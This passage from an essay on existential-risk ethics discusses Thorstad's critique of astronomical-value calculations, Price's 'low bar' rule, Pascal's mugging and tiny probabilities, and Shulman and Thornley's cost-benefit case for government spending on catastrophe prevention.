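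This value does not depend on the risk r. A tenfold cut in this century's risk is worth 0.9 of a century whether that risk was 10% or 1%, and removing it entirely is worth one century. If the risk stays high in later centuries, the people saved in this one will probably not have a long future anyway. A high risk is therefore not in itself a reason to expect enormous benefits from reducing it, though people who think existential risk is high sometimes treat it as one.

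Reducing risk now is worth far more if the present is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is 10% this century but 0.01% in every later one. Survivors can then expect about 10,000 more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 100 centuries. If the risk is 10% in every century, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad doesn't deny that humanity could be in such a "time of perils", but he thinks anyone who relies on the idea needs good evidence that the danger will fall so far and stay low.

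In his best-known calculation, Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives over a billion years. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad objects that such calculations use the total risk over the whole future, while people can usually affect only near-term risk. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about 1.4 in a million per century. By comparison, Toby Ord put this century's risk at one in six.

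Thorstad's other two criticisms are that these calculations ignore the risks that would remain, and that they assume an extremely large future population without explaining why people would choose to have so many children. Correcting all three mistakes greatly lowers the estimated benefits, but doesn't affect the value of saving the people alive now, which depends only on the chance of a catastrophe in their lifetimes.

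### A low bar for attention

The philosopher Huw Price proposes a more modest rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The more damage a failure could do, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price thinks critics who dismiss existential risk from AI as a distraction often overlook this. To set a danger aside, they have to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just uncertain.

Hospitals already follow a rule of this kind. Emergency room doctors investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse. Price's example of the opposite mistake is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before, engineers warned that cold weather could make rubber seals in the boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure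 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

For AI that could threaten humanity, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident per ten million flights. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 800 expected deaths. That probability is also 100 million times the yearly limit that Kent derived from the rules for nuclear waste.

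Price's rule is easier to accept than a ban on all risks of ruin because it is first about what deserves attention. Checking a warning usually takes little effort, and people can stop if they find nothing. The rule alone doesn't determine how much they should then spend, and it has no obvious lower limit.

### Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities

Price considers this objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version of the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely he thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet on average.

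If tiny probabilities always count in full, anyone who describes a large enough disaster can demand any precaution. Price accepts this worry as reasonable and says people have to rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible. He thinks the worry is irrelevant to AI, because many experts give probabilities that are nowhere near tiny. This answer works for a 10% or even a 0.1% risk, but it helps less with particle colliders, or with a programme that might lower the risk from AI by one in a billion.

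Some philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, argue that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but people would have to choose a cut-off, and many risks just below it could add up to a large one. That could happen if a regulator judged each mirror-bacteria laboratory separately. A cut-off is safer if it applies to the total risk from all similar decisions.

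Others defend giving tiny probabilities their full weight. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why this is hard to avoid. Suppose someone is certain to receive a benefit and can swap it for a 99% chance of one ten times as large. The swap looks clearly worthwhile, and so does another that again multiplies the benefit by ten and the chance by 0.99. But after 2,000 such swaps, the chance of receiving anything is about one in 540 million.

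Anyone who dislikes the final gamble must either refuse one of the swaps, although it offers far more at a slightly lower probability, or accept that each gamble is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all the options unattractive. The same reasoning applies to losses, so neither a cut-off nor plain averaging gives a comfortable rule for very unlikely disasters.

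### Preventing catastrophes without counting the distant future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments can avoid most of this dispute. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments now do, even if it counts only citizens alive today and values their lives at the figures governments already use to judge road safety and pollution rules.

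About 340 million people live in the United States, so a programme that cut the chance of everyone dying over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average. At $10M per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per US resident. A programme costing $10bn would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about three in a million.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out distant generations. If governments gave every possible future person equal weight, they might have to impose extreme sacrifices on people living now to reduce existential risk slightly. Voters would reject that, so a democratic government couldn't adopt it. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

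Thorstad's criticisms have little force against this argument, because it doesn't depend on a long future. It also doesn't need infinite losses or probabilities of one in a billion. Its weak point is the estimate of how much a programme reduces risk. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, but nobody can observe whether a treaty or an AI safety programme has lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, by a thousandth of that or not at all. A government can still work out how large the reduction would have to be for a programme to be worthwhile, and then ask whether experts find that plausible.

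The value of $10M per life may not apply to such a programme either. Economists derive it from choices about small personal risks, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay. People might pay more to prevent a disaster that would also kill their children and end their country, or less if they doubted the programme would work.

Even a government that followed this advice would stop spending once further safety cost more than its citizens would pay to protect their own lives. Someone who cares about the distant future would want it to keep spending. Shulman and Thornley would let governments add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, an amount they expect to be modest.
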